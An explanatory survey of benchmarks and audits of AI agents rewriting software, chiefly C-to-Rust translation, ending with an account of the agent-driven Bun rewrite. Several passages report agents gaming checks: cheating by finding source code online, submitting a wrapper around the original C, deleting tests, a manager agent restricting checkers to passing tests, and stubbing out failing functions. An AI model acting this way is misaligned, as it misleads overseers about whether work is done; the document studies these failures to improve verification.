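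Effort probably explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench, against $251 on MirrorCode's gotree task. ProgramBench allowed six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of runs the agent submitted its work before reaching either limit. A ProgramBench agent has to notice on its own that something is missing, whereas a MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests and find out that it hasn't finished.

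The rewrites that passed at least 75% of the tests were also shorter than the originals, with a median length of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068. The tests don't measure how clearly the code is organised, how fast it runs or how much memory it uses.

### Writing the behaviour down before coding

On ProgramBench, one agent using GPT-5.5 tried to rebuild gomplate, a template tool with a large library of functions in named groups. The agent listed all the groups at its fourth step, but it never mentioned six of them again and left those six out of its program, which caused 126 test failures.

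*SpecFirst* tries to prevent this by splitting the job between two agents. The first only explores the original program. It tries extreme values, provokes errors and combines options, then writes up what it finds under six headings, such as flags, output format and edge cases. The second agent writes the code, using this description, the documentation and the original program. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, the average share of tests passed rose for each of the four models.

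| Model | One agent | Description first | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |

The paper's headline improvements of 6.9% to 21.3% are relative to the starting score. In percentage points, they range from 2.7 to 7.2. The change was most noticeable among programs that passed nearly all their tests. With GPT-5.5, the number of programs passing at least 95% of their tests rose from 3 to 13.

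The researchers also examined 50 failed tests to find the cause of each failure. In 52% of cases, the description was right but the code didn't follow it. In another 40%, the description was vague, wrong or omitted the relevant behaviour. The test environment caused the remaining failures. Writing the behaviour down therefore still allows many errors, but it gives the overseer a document to read and correct before any code exists.

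It's less clear that the document itself explains the better result. The two-agent system cost more. *SpecFirst* rejects the extra spending as an explanation because the single agents always stopped with budget left, but they might have done just as well if forced to explore for longer.

Another experiment on ProgramBench suggests that exploring the original program matters. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave a lead agent a team of helpers. When the helpers only explored the original and planned, the team scored as well as one that used helpers at every stage, and it cost half as much. Several agents can try out more of the original's features than one can, and cheap models were good enough for this work. When the same cheap models wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead agent alone.

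### Changing the technology as well as keeping the behaviour

An overseer who wants a C library rewritten in Rust can't check the work only by comparing its output with the original's. An agent that leaves the C code unchanged will pass every such test, however many there are. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this problem "blindness" in *SWE Refactor Bench* and built a benchmark to address it.

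The benchmark has 20 tasks based on real open-source projects. Seven change the programming language, seven the framework, three the platform and three the build tools. The agent can read the original source, unlike on ProgramBench. Each submission goes through three stages.

1. An AI judge reads both versions and decides whether the new technology has really replaced the old, taking the majority of three readings on each criterion.
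2. The submission has to pass every one of a fixed set of tests recorded from the original, about 6,500 per task on average.
3. Six AI agents get an hour each to find an input on which the two versions differ. They have to supply a test that runs, and it has to pass on the original and fail on the submission.

Eight models at various effort settings made 520 attempts in total.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
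| Not migrated, and failed some fixed tests | 150 |
| Not migrated, but passed every fixed test | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed some fixed tests | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed test, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, Hong and colleagues describe 252 as having broken the original's behaviour. A single failed test was enough to count, so the figure includes both large and tiny failures. Roughly 110 of the 252 passed at least 99% of the tests. The 252 doesn't include another 60 runs in which the searching agents later found a difference. With those included, 312 of the 340 completed migrations, or 92%, had a known divergence.

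A program that fails only one test can still have a serious fault. Four models moved the same web application from one framework to another, and each failed only one of 21,769 tests, the same one in every case. The original sends visitors to an address ending in `/#/` and the new versions don't, which Hong and colleagues say breaks every bookmark and shared link. The new gotree also failed only one test, but its fault affects a command that few people use. Somebody has to read the failed test to know how serious the fault is.

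The differences found in the last stage were more obscure. For example, the original program, which reads YAML data, treats `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time despite the comma in place of the usual decimal point, while the Zig rewrite treats it as ordinary text. The author of the fixed tests would have had to know about a quirk of the original's time-reading library to include that case.

If the fixed tests were random inputs, passing 6,500 of them would put the divergence rate below about one in 2,000. But when the searching agents found a difference, they took a median of 17 minutes. Like an attacker, they could read both versions and target places where the two might differ.

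The result also depends on the searcher. The two searchers that used Claude Opus 5 each found a difference in more than half of the 88 submissions they examined, while the other four each found one in 22% to 26%. Without the two Opus 5 searchers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 runs instead of 28. A better searcher would presumably reject some of the 28.

The first stage involves a judgement that some overseers would make differently. Two software researchers checked 156 of the runs and agreed with the AI judge on 140. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Five of the 30 "blind" runs did translate a C program into Rust, but the judge rejected them because they followed the original statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, and so gained none of the safety that was the reason for the move. An organisation that mainly wanted to stop maintaining C might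 have accepted them.

Tasks that changed the language were the hardest, with 4 of 182 runs accepted. The best model setting, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort level, scored 47 out of 100, but only 5 of its 20 runs were accepted. A submission gets 40 points for passing the first two stages and 10 more for each searcher that finds nothing, so a submission that all six searchers break still scores 40.

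### Newer models on a similar test

Later models pass more tests but still seldom produce an exact copy. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models translate 30 command-line programs into four other languages each, and ten COBOL programs into Java. At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the most hidden tests, 69.8%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

Vals AI's analysis of perfect scores, apparently written before the top two models were added to the table, found that only Claude Fable 5 had fully reproduced any command-line programs, succeeding on 6 of 120 translations. GPT-6 Astra had no perfect scores on those tasks, although its average was higher, at 67.5% against 60.1%. Someone overseeing a rewrite who needs an exact replacement could therefore pick the wrong model by comparing averages. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that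 uses revised tests.

### What the models may already know

Most of these programs are open source, so the models probably saw them in training and may score better here than they would on an overseer's private program. An agent that partly recalls gotree's source may reproduce how it handles unusual dates without testing any.

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents solved several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't fully explain the results. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that memorisation helped.

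In another check, Yang and colleagues made the agents write in a different language from the original program's. If the agents were mostly reproducing memorized code, they should have done worse. The two Claude Opus models did, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the rest barely changed. The test is fairly weak, since a model that has memorized a program in Go may be able to translate it as it writes.

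Commit0 is an older benchmark in which agents rebuild public Python libraries. Models now score close to the maximum on it, and Samway and colleagues think this is probably because the models trained on those libraries.

Agents also sometimes look up the original program when they can. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges decided that three of the models had cheated on 20% to 36% of the tasks, nearly always by finding the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers concluded that it was safer to cut off internet access.

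### Programs that are easy to compare

The benchmarks also favour programs whose behaviour is easy to record. ProgramBench discards any test on which the original program gives varying results, and MirrorCode compares printed text. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the targets are mostly collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time without much design.

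*SpecFirst* acknowledges that its findings may not apply to graphical programs, programs that behave differently from run to run, or several programs that communicate. It also argues that most maintenance and migration work does involve something an agent can query, such as a running web service. That's true, but a live system is harder to query than a copy of gotree in a sandbox. A test order sent to a shop's real system might charge a customer, and the response might depend on yesterday's stock levels.

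Much software work has no reference, because the owner wants something the old program doesn't do. Even in a rewrite, the owner may want to change some of the old behaviour, and the original is the wrong reference for those parts. These benchmarks measure how well agents work when they can get an exact answer to every question with almost no effort. The scores probably overstate how well the same agents would do without such answers.

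### The comparison as a training signal

A harness that grades rewrites automatically could also grade practice attempts while a model is being trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more common. With a reference *R*, a rewrite *W* and *N* test inputs, the simplest reward is the share of inputs on which they agree:

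reward = (number of inputs *xᵢ* for which *O(R, xᵢ)* = *O(W, xᵢ)*) / *N*.

In Jain's R2E system, a language model writes harnesses for functions in real GitHub projects. Each harness tests a new version of a function against the original. Jain used these harnesses to evaluate models, but used ordinary test suites for training. DeepSWE, an agent trained with rewards only for passing such tests, fixed 42.2% of the bugs in a standard benchmark on the first attempt.

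Another of his projects comes closer to training on a comparison with existing code. It used a model to tidy up example programs and kept each new version only if it still passed the original's tests. Training on 15% of the tidied examples worked as well as training on the full set. Yang and colleagues note that their method of building ProgramBench tasks could also supply training data.

The choice of pass mark would matter even more in training than in evaluation. If training rewarded only perfect rewrites, none of the first nine models on ProgramBench would have received any reward, so there would have been no successes to reinforce. Rewarding the share of matching outputs avoids that problem, but a model could then get most of the reward from common cases and learn little about rare ones.

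Training would also make any shortcut more common. If the original program were available during scoring, the easiest way to earn a perfect reward would be to call it. If the task were to translate the program into another language, the easiest way would be to leave the code unchanged. Epoch AI's separate sandbox blocks the first shortcut, and Hong and colleagues' audit is meant to catch the second. Neither would stop a model from learning to copy the original's faults, since copying them earns the reward.

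## Audits of machine-translated code against the original

Benchmark scores and the success rates that developers report for their translation tools are only as reliable as the tests behind them. One way to check a success rate is to compare the translations a tool has accepted with the original program again, using different inputs. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for translations from C to Rust.

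C programmers manage memory themselves, and mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer let attackers break into systems. Rust's compiler rejects most of these mistakes. DARPA (2024), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the TRACTOR programme to automate translation from C to Rust, noting that the department has long-lived systems that depend disproportionately on languages like C. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, bug-finding tools are not enough, and the translations should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results and publishes the benchmarks (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*).

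Language models can easily produce some Rust, but it is hard to tell whether a given translation is good. Dan Wallach, who ran DARPA's TRACTOR programme, said that a chatbot's output is "often very good, but not always", according to ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes a $5 million TRACTOR award to a team from four universities for tools that convert C "safely and verifiably".

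Models have become much better at translating code since Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) catalogued translation bugs in *Lost in Translation*. They had seven models translate 1,700 code samples between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. GPT-4 got 47.3% right and the weakest model 2.1%. More than three-quarters of the failures did not compile. Eight people spent 630 hours sorting GPT-4's faulty translations into 15 kinds of bug, such as choosing a data type that behaves differently in the new language. Samples with more tests failed more often. Pan and colleagues took this to mean that thorough tests expose more faults, though the samples with more tests may have been harder.

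Today's agents compile their code and fix the errors the compiler reports, so most remaining failures are programs that run but give wrong answers, which are harder to notice.

### Eleven translators tested again

In November 2026, *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C to Rust. In 25 of them, the model repairs its translation after running it on test inputs, but only six of those 25 report results on inputs that weren't used in the repair. Only Heimdall's developers had tested their system's check on translations known to be wrong.

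Hassnain could run both the original C and the translated Rust published for eleven systems. He generated new inputs with fixed scripts, ran both versions on them, and compared every output, including exit codes, written files and callbacks. He then traced each difference to its cause in the Rust code.

All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 were plain errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, 56 of which contained a plain error.

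| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by the system's check | Planted bugs caught by the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | at least 60–78% |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | not reported |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
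| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | no record | not reported |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no record | not reported |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no record | 91% |

The table's rows add up to nearly 1,000 translations, and about one in eight had a known defect, a lower rate than "all eleven" suggests. The translations range from a single short function to a whole library, and the larger ones were more often defective. Three of the four C2SaferRust utilities had known defects, compared with only 6 of FLOURINE's 286 small functions.

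For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the check as released missed the defect because it never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect.

### Which differences count

A re-test like this can easily produce false alarms, because C leaves the result of many operations undefined and a translation may then do anything. Hassnain counted a divergence only if the C passed three tests on that input:

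- Two compilers' error detectors, which watch a running program for memory errors and undefined operations, reported nothing.
- The C gave the same result at three levels of compiler optimisation. A program that reads memory it never set will often change its answer between levels.
- The C gave the same result whether the compiler treated its character type as signed or unsigned, a choice that the language leaves open.

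He also excluded inputs that break a condition stated in the original's comments or documentation, and added three narrower exclusions after seeing the cases they covered. These late additions could bias the count, but they removed only 3 of 180 candidates. An AI assistant grouped and labelled the divergences. One author relabelled a sample of 12 without seeing the assistant's answers and disagreed about whether to count two of them, so a full second reading might change the total slightly.

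One case Hassnain excluded was a C program that passes an out-of-range number to `atoi`. The difference is therefore not among the 160, though an owner whose customers rely on the old result would want to know about it.

Another reason the 160 is a minimum is that Hassnain's harness misses bugs. He tested it by mutation analysis, planting small bugs in translations that agreed with the C. The harness caught 91% of them in PtrTrans's one project but only 20% in C2SaferRust's utilities, where most of the bugs it missed were in code that his inputs never ran. It found nine real defects in those utilities and surely missed others. Dividing nine by 0.2 would not give a reliable total, because planted bugs such as a reversed comparison sign are not typical of a language model's mistakes.

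### Four defects

The first defect is in a function that VERT's records mark as having passed two checks, one with a fuzzer and one with Kani, a tool that checks every input within a bound. VERT mechanically translates the original C into Rust through a low-level format called WebAssembly, then compares the model's Rust with that translation, using the fuzzer and, where it can, Kani. The function should return the *n*th hexagonal number, *n*(2*n* − 1), but the model's version adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*². For *n* = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9.

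Kani reports success when no permitted input makes the comparison fail. In the released harness, the Rust code runs on the fixed value 12 before the copy of the C code draws its own input, and no run reaches the line that compares the results. Kani therefore reports success without comparing anything, which is called a vacuous proof. None of the 90 Kani passes in VERT's records reached its comparison, and 21 were for functions with defects.

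Repairing the harness so that both versions ran on the same input would not have been enough. The copy of the C could only draw 0 or 1, and *n*² equals *n*(2*n* − 1) at both values. Kani would have produced a valid proof, but the function would still have been wrong from 2 upwards. An overseer can check whether Kani reaches the comparison by replacing it with an assertion that is always false. If Kani still reports success, it never reached that line. Detecting the error from 2 upwards requires a larger bound.

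VERT's fuzzer did no better as released. Its command only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmarks have any. The records don't show which mode VERT's developers used, so their original fuzzing may have been stronger than what they published.

The second defect is in the standard utility `tail`. `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but C2SaferRust's version prints the last three lines. The C program stores the choice between bytes and lines in a variable that the rest of the program reads, but the model stored it in a new local variable that nothing else uses. The system logged the rewrite as passing, but when Hassnain reran the system's tests, the released version failed one because of this defect.

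In the third case, a function from a small text library should append a given number of characters to a buffer. Given "hello" and a length of 1, the C code appends "h", while His2Trans's Rust ignores the length and appends the whole word. The Rust fails the library's own test for this function, but His2Trans had instead run 14 tests of its own, none of which called the function.

The fourth is a family of defects in reading numbers. ACTOR translates a collection of DARPA test programs, and about half of its 57 defects are of this kind. When C's `scanf` reads an integer, it skips the space in " 12" and reads 12, and it takes only the 3 from "3.14". Rust's built-in parser rejects both inputs, the same mismatch as in the port of `atoi`. Of the 26 defective translations that ACTOR counted as correct, 14 differ from the C only in this way. Such inputs might never occur in a program that reads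 tidy files written by another program, but they will soon occur in one that reads what people type.

### Partial comparisons and full ones

Some checks ran an input that exposed the defect but examined too little of the result to detect it. RustMap's translation of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, and the ordinary decompressor cannot open these files. RustMap's check first passed the output through a recovery tool for damaged archives, which repaired it. SACTOR's translation of a poker calculator failed its test and printed a failure message, but the test program still exited with the code for success, and SACTOR read only the exit code.

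Even a very large number of tests will miss a difference that occurs only outside the range of inputs they cover. Syzygy reports that its Rust translation of the compressor Zopfli passed tests on a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. That range excludes the empty file, for which the original C program writes a short closing block and the Rust translation writes nothing.

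Full comparison worked in the systems that used it. Hassnain replayed 1,129 inputs from ACTOR's records with his own harness, and they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. FLOURINE, which fuzzes the C and the Rust together, had rejected all six of its defective files. They were released because of a packaging error. For 20 of FLOURINE's 286 functions, the release contained the model's first attempt instead of the version that later passed. One of these first attempts adds four bytes that it should pack into a single number, so it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992.

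Based on these cases, Hassnain advises developers to compare every output on held-out inputs, make sure that the verifier reaches its comparison step, release exactly what the check accepted, and report how they tested the check. An overseer could ask the same of an agent's rewrite. Releasing exactly what was accepted is the easiest step to forget, and it takes almost no work because it only requires rerunning the check on the files that will ship.

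### When the translation is right and the original is wrong

In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust differs from the C because it follows a bug fix or a recorded expected output. AdaTrans, for instance, translates solutions to programming puzzles and repairs the Rust until it gives the answers listed for each puzzle. For 7 of the 100 puzzles that Hassnain tested, the C program doesn't give the listed answers. Three of the defective translations give the listed answers rather than the C program's. In the text library from His2Trans, one "defect" makes the Rust correct where the C is wrong.

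Hassnain counts these 12 cases as defects because he uses the original C program as the oracle. That is consistent, though many owners would be pleased with the result. Excluding all 12 leaves 148 defects and changes none of his conclusions. The practical difficulty is that the agent had two specifications, a program and a list of answers, and nobody had said which should take precedence.

Memory errors pose a larger version of the same problem. Hassnain's rule discards any input that triggers a memory error in the C code, yet removing those errors is the main reason to move to Rust. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examined those inputs by running four tools that try to produce safer Rust on 116 small C programs from a public test collection, each with a known memory bug. Two of the tools use only program analysis, and two use a language model.

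Of the 464 resulting programs, 342 did not compile at first. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 repaired most of them, leaving 413 to evaluate.

| Tool | Uses a language model | Programs evaluated | Original bug gone | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust-analyze | no | 87 | 39 | 52 |
| CROWN | no | 105 | 4 | 11 |
| C2SaferRust | yes | 105 | 84 | 8 |
| FLOURINE | yes | 116 | 109 | 6 |
| Total | | 413 | 236 | 77 |

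After translation, 177 programs, or 43%, still had the bug that the translation was meant to remove. The tools that used a language model removed 87% of the bugs, while the other two tools removed 22%.

The bugs remained mostly where a tool had fallen back on code marked "unsafe", which switches off Rust's protections. CROWN keeps C-style pointers whenever a function is too complicated for its analysis. After five failed attempts to make a function compile, C2SaferRust reverts to a mechanical translation that still contains the old bug. FLOURINE's prompt specified safe Rust, but the model sometimes wrote unsafe code anyway. In one program, it used unsafe code to free memory that Rust was already going to free, which created a new bug.

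Most of the new bugs, 46 of the 77, involve a panic, which is Rust's way of stopping a program when something goes wrong. If C code calls a Rust function and the panic spreads back into the C, the behaviour is undefined. This is a danger for teams that replace a program piece by piece, but not for those that translate it all at once. Chen and colleagues sometimes count one panic twice, as the end of an old bug and the start of a new one. They explain why, but it means the columns overlap.

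The researchers chose short, artificial test programs, partly because the tools couldn't read large real programs such as OpenSSL. They also didn't check whether the Rust otherwise behaved like the C, so a translation that removed the memory bug but produced wrong output would not appear in the table.

### Comparing formulas instead of outputs

One response to weak checks is to run more inputs, and another is to compare the two programs symbolically. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) does the latter one function at a time. It runs the C and Rust versions with symbols in place of input values, works out a formula for each output, and compares the formulas.

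Audits against the original find faults that ordinary tests tend to miss. For example, a function in one library reads a character from UTF-8 text. If the encoding is invalid, the original C code reports an error and returns the first byte. GPT-4o's translation reports the same error but returns a half-decoded value. The library's tests check only the error code, so both versions pass.

GPT-4o translated five small C projects into Rust, and 158 of the 176 functions compiled. RustAssure compared the output formulas of the C and Rust versions, and 72% matched. It draws each formula as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, so it can report a mismatch between two formulas that always give the same number. Bai and Palit checked the reported mismatches in two libraries by hand and found that 86% and 88% were real bugs.

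They found no bugs in those libraries that RustAssure had missed. But the tool can miss errors in what the tested code passes to other functions, because it replaces each function the code calls with a stand-in that returns an unknown value. Hassnain later found such an error in one of the two libraries, a CSV parser that passes each field to a function supplied by the user. With one option switched on, the C version passes a special value for an unquoted empty field, to distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. GPT-4o's version does not distinguish them. RustAssure's records contain no verdict on that function, and its check could not have detected the difference.

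### A proof with conditions

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) went further and proved that the C and Rust versions of entire eBPF programs match. These programs are small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel, usually to monitor or filter activity, and they are a favourable case for such proofs. The kernel refuses to load one unless it can verify that the program will finish, so a tool may be able to follow every path. Both versions also compile to the same low-level instruction set, which removes many superficial differences between the languages.

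Heimdall's check covers what each program returns, stores and reports. Its solver looks for an input *x* for which

*S(x)* is true and *C(x)* ≠ *R(x)*,

where *C* and *R* stand for all the results of the two versions and *S* is a safety condition. A proof therefore covers only the inputs that satisfy *S*. If the solver finds a difference, the agent can use that input for repair.

The condition *S* requires that every call the program makes to the kernel's built-in functions succeeds, and that any memory the C code leaves unset reads as zero. The second requirement handles bugs like the one in `bashreadline`, which reports the commands that people type. The C version sends an 84-byte record without clearing it first, so after a short command the rest of the record contains leftover kernel memory, including addresses useful to an attacker. The Rust version fixes the leak by filling the record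 with zeros, and the proof still holds because the two versions count as equal under *S*. Because of the first requirement, the proof doesn't cover what the Rust version does when a call to the kernel fails.

Heimdall proved a match for 109 of 115 programs, at an average cost of about $3 each. In a comparison on 51 programs, coding agents without Heimdall's checks produced translations that all compiled, but only 2 to 6 of each agent's translations passed the kernel's checks, a set of safety rules, and the proof of equivalence. With feedback from those checks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 50 translations that passed. The low pass rates without feedback partly reflect strict standards. Over a quarter of the failed proofs across all the set-ups occurred because the translation kept data in a different kind of storage, which may matter only to software that reads that storage directly.

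The agent repaired its work using the same check that then accepted it. This would be a serious weakness if the check were a finite set of tests, but a proof covers every input under the condition, so there are no inputs to hold out. The remaining risk is that Heimdall misrepresents how the programs run. Dasu and colleagues ran ten of the translated programs alongside the originals, 100 times each, and the records matched every time.

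Sometimes the solver finds a difference caused by a bug in the original C. For example, `biostacks` allocates space for a 16-character command name but mistakenly tells the kernel there is room for only eight, so the kernel cuts long names short. The Rust library doesn't take a length from the programmer, so the translation can't easily repeat the mistake, and it returns the full names. A model then judges whether the difference is a mistranslation or a bug in the original. Repair continues if the model decides it is a mistranslation; otherwise the run stops and a person decides. This process found nine bugs in real programs, and developers have fixed eight.

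Here the new language made some of the original program's defects hard to reproduce, so comparing the two versions exposed them. This depends on the target language having stricter interfaces and on someone reading the differences before the agent removes them.

Program size is the main limit. The solver could not finish any part of three of the 115 programs because they were too large, and it finished only some parts of another three. Most of the collection averages a few hundred lines or less per program.

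### An agent that looks for disagreements

*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests translations of ordinary programs that are too large for formal proof. Its system, ACToR (unrelated to ACTOR), uses two agents. One translates a C program and makes the translation pass 15 starting tests. The other reads both versions, writes a fuzzer suited to that program, and adds three tests on which the versions behave differently. The first agent then fixes the translation to pass the new tests, and the cycle repeats ten times.

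With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pass rate on six utilities with separate hidden tests rose from 89.2% to 98.2%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.7% without a second agent. On seven of C2SaferRust's translations, the method raised the pass rate from 76.3% to 92.9%.

Li and colleagues also translated 57 BSD utilities and compared ACToR with a version whose second agent only tried to execute more lines of the C. Having no neutral tests, they ran each system's translations on the other's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage version's tests, while the coverage version's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's. The gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because an attacker selected ACToR's tests for being difficult. But the coverage version's tests ran about as much of the code and clearly gave its translator much less to fix. On the six utilities, running the coverage version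 longer at equal cost didn't close the gap.

The method works only on programs that run from the command line and give the same output every time. It doesn't handle libraries, because somebody would have to write a matching test driver for them in each language.

### Whole interpreters

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated much larger programs. These were six interpreters, which run code written in another language, of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Their system, Reboot, first strips features out of the C code until almost nothing is left. The smallest version of the JavaScript interpreter mujs, for example, could only print a fixed piece of text. Reboot translates the smallest version of each interpreter, then restores the features a few at a time, testing at every stage. Each interpreter took 28 to 90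 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed human intervention 1 to 11 times.

All six translations passed every test that Reboot had access to. The researchers then ran tests that they had written separately and kept hidden.

| Interpreter | Tests available to Reboot | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| wren | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
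| mujs | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
| pocketpy | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

An overseer who saw only the middle column would have accepted all six. Wang and colleagues also translated mujs without removing and restoring features. Like Reboot's translation, this version passed all 187 available tests. They then ran both on 9,853 tests from the official JavaScript conformance suite, all of which the original C passes. Reboot's translation passed 84% and the other passed 36%.

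Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models would probably do better. The researchers also made only one attempt per interpreter because of the cost, so the ranking in the table may be partly due to luck.

The move to Rust delivered most of the safety that motivated it. Wang and colleagues put 20 old security holes back into mujs, translated it, and ran the original attacks on the translation. Fourteen no longer worked. Four still crashed the program but could no longer corrupt its memory. The other two still exhausted the program's stack by making it recurse too deeply, which Rust doesn't prevent.

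The agents that checked the work also needed checking. On mujs, an agent responsible for updating the tests removed 21 of them, and a person had to correct it. The worst case came when the agents had to translate pocketpy, the largest interpreter, in one piece. The translating agent first submitted a program that just ran the original C code. After another agent caught this, the manager agent declared the task too complex and gave up. The researchers removed its option to quit and tried again. This time the manager told the checking agents to look only at the tests that already passed, which still satisfied the rule that it call them before finishing.

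## Reports from full rewrites carried out by agents

The interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated had at most 23,000 lines. In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a program more than twenty times as large. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. The agents rewrote the 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in 11 days, and the Bun team released the new version in August.

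Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, directed the rewrite and wrote the main account of it, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). In it, he discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic also makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun.

### How the agents worked

Bun mixes memory that the JavaScript engine frees automatically with memory that the Zig code has to free by hand, and mistakes at the boundary kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner wanted the Rust port to look as if a tool had converted the Zig line by line, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. The team would make the code more natural Rust later.

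Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a porting guide. Agents then recorded, for every field of every data structure, how long the memory behind it had to stay valid, which Zig leaves implicit but Rust often requires the code to state. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

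At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, where they saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner argues that an agent that has written code wants it accepted, much as a person would.

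The reviewers found serious bugs in code that compiled. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a data channel. The library closes the channel a moment after the call, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a copy of the code began undoing one another's work with version-control commands, and Sumner had to ban those commands. Later he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some did so by stubbing out the functions that had errors, replacing their contents with placeholders. The stubs passed because the compiler was the only acceptance check at that stage. These agents also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and he says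 the problem stopped within a few hours.

Before the merge, model use cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the $165,000 doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests.

### A suite with a million assertions

The change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 2,500 hours to read them. Sumner read a good deal of the code alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but he relied mainly on Bun's test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on the rewrite without translation.

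When the suite first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. On 14 May, the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the rewrite. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

That check mattered more than usual because Bun's tests run on Bun's own test runner, which the agents had just translated. If the translated runner had ignored failed assertions, it would have reported every test as passing.

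The number of assertions is a poor measure of how many kinds of behaviour they cover, since one test can make thousands of assertions in a loop. Sumner gives no figures for code coverage or planted bugs. The agents also used the failing tests as their to-do list, so none of the tests were held out.

Sometimes a test failed because the rewrite had improved the program. One test gives Bun a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep and expects an error, because the Zig version would run out of stack space. The Rust version uses less stack space and read the file successfully, so the test failed. The expected error reflected a limit of the old program that no user would have wanted.

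### Nineteen regressions that passed every test

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port, and the team had fixed them all. He explains four and says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

The first involves an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true and stops the program if it isn't. Bun's development server keeps a record of which files to reload when a programmer edits them. The Zig code added a file to that record inside an assertion, roughly `assert(add(file) == expected)`. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file before checking the result. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds, along with the call that adds the file. Reloading then broke in release builds for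 some projects that use React, while debug builds, which developers use while working, behaved correctly.

The second is about text in UTF-16, an encoding that uses two or four bytes per character. A file with an odd number of bytes has one left over, which Bun's Zig code ignored. The Rust library function that replaced this code panics instead, so reading a damaged text file could crash the process. The fix was to ignore the last byte again.

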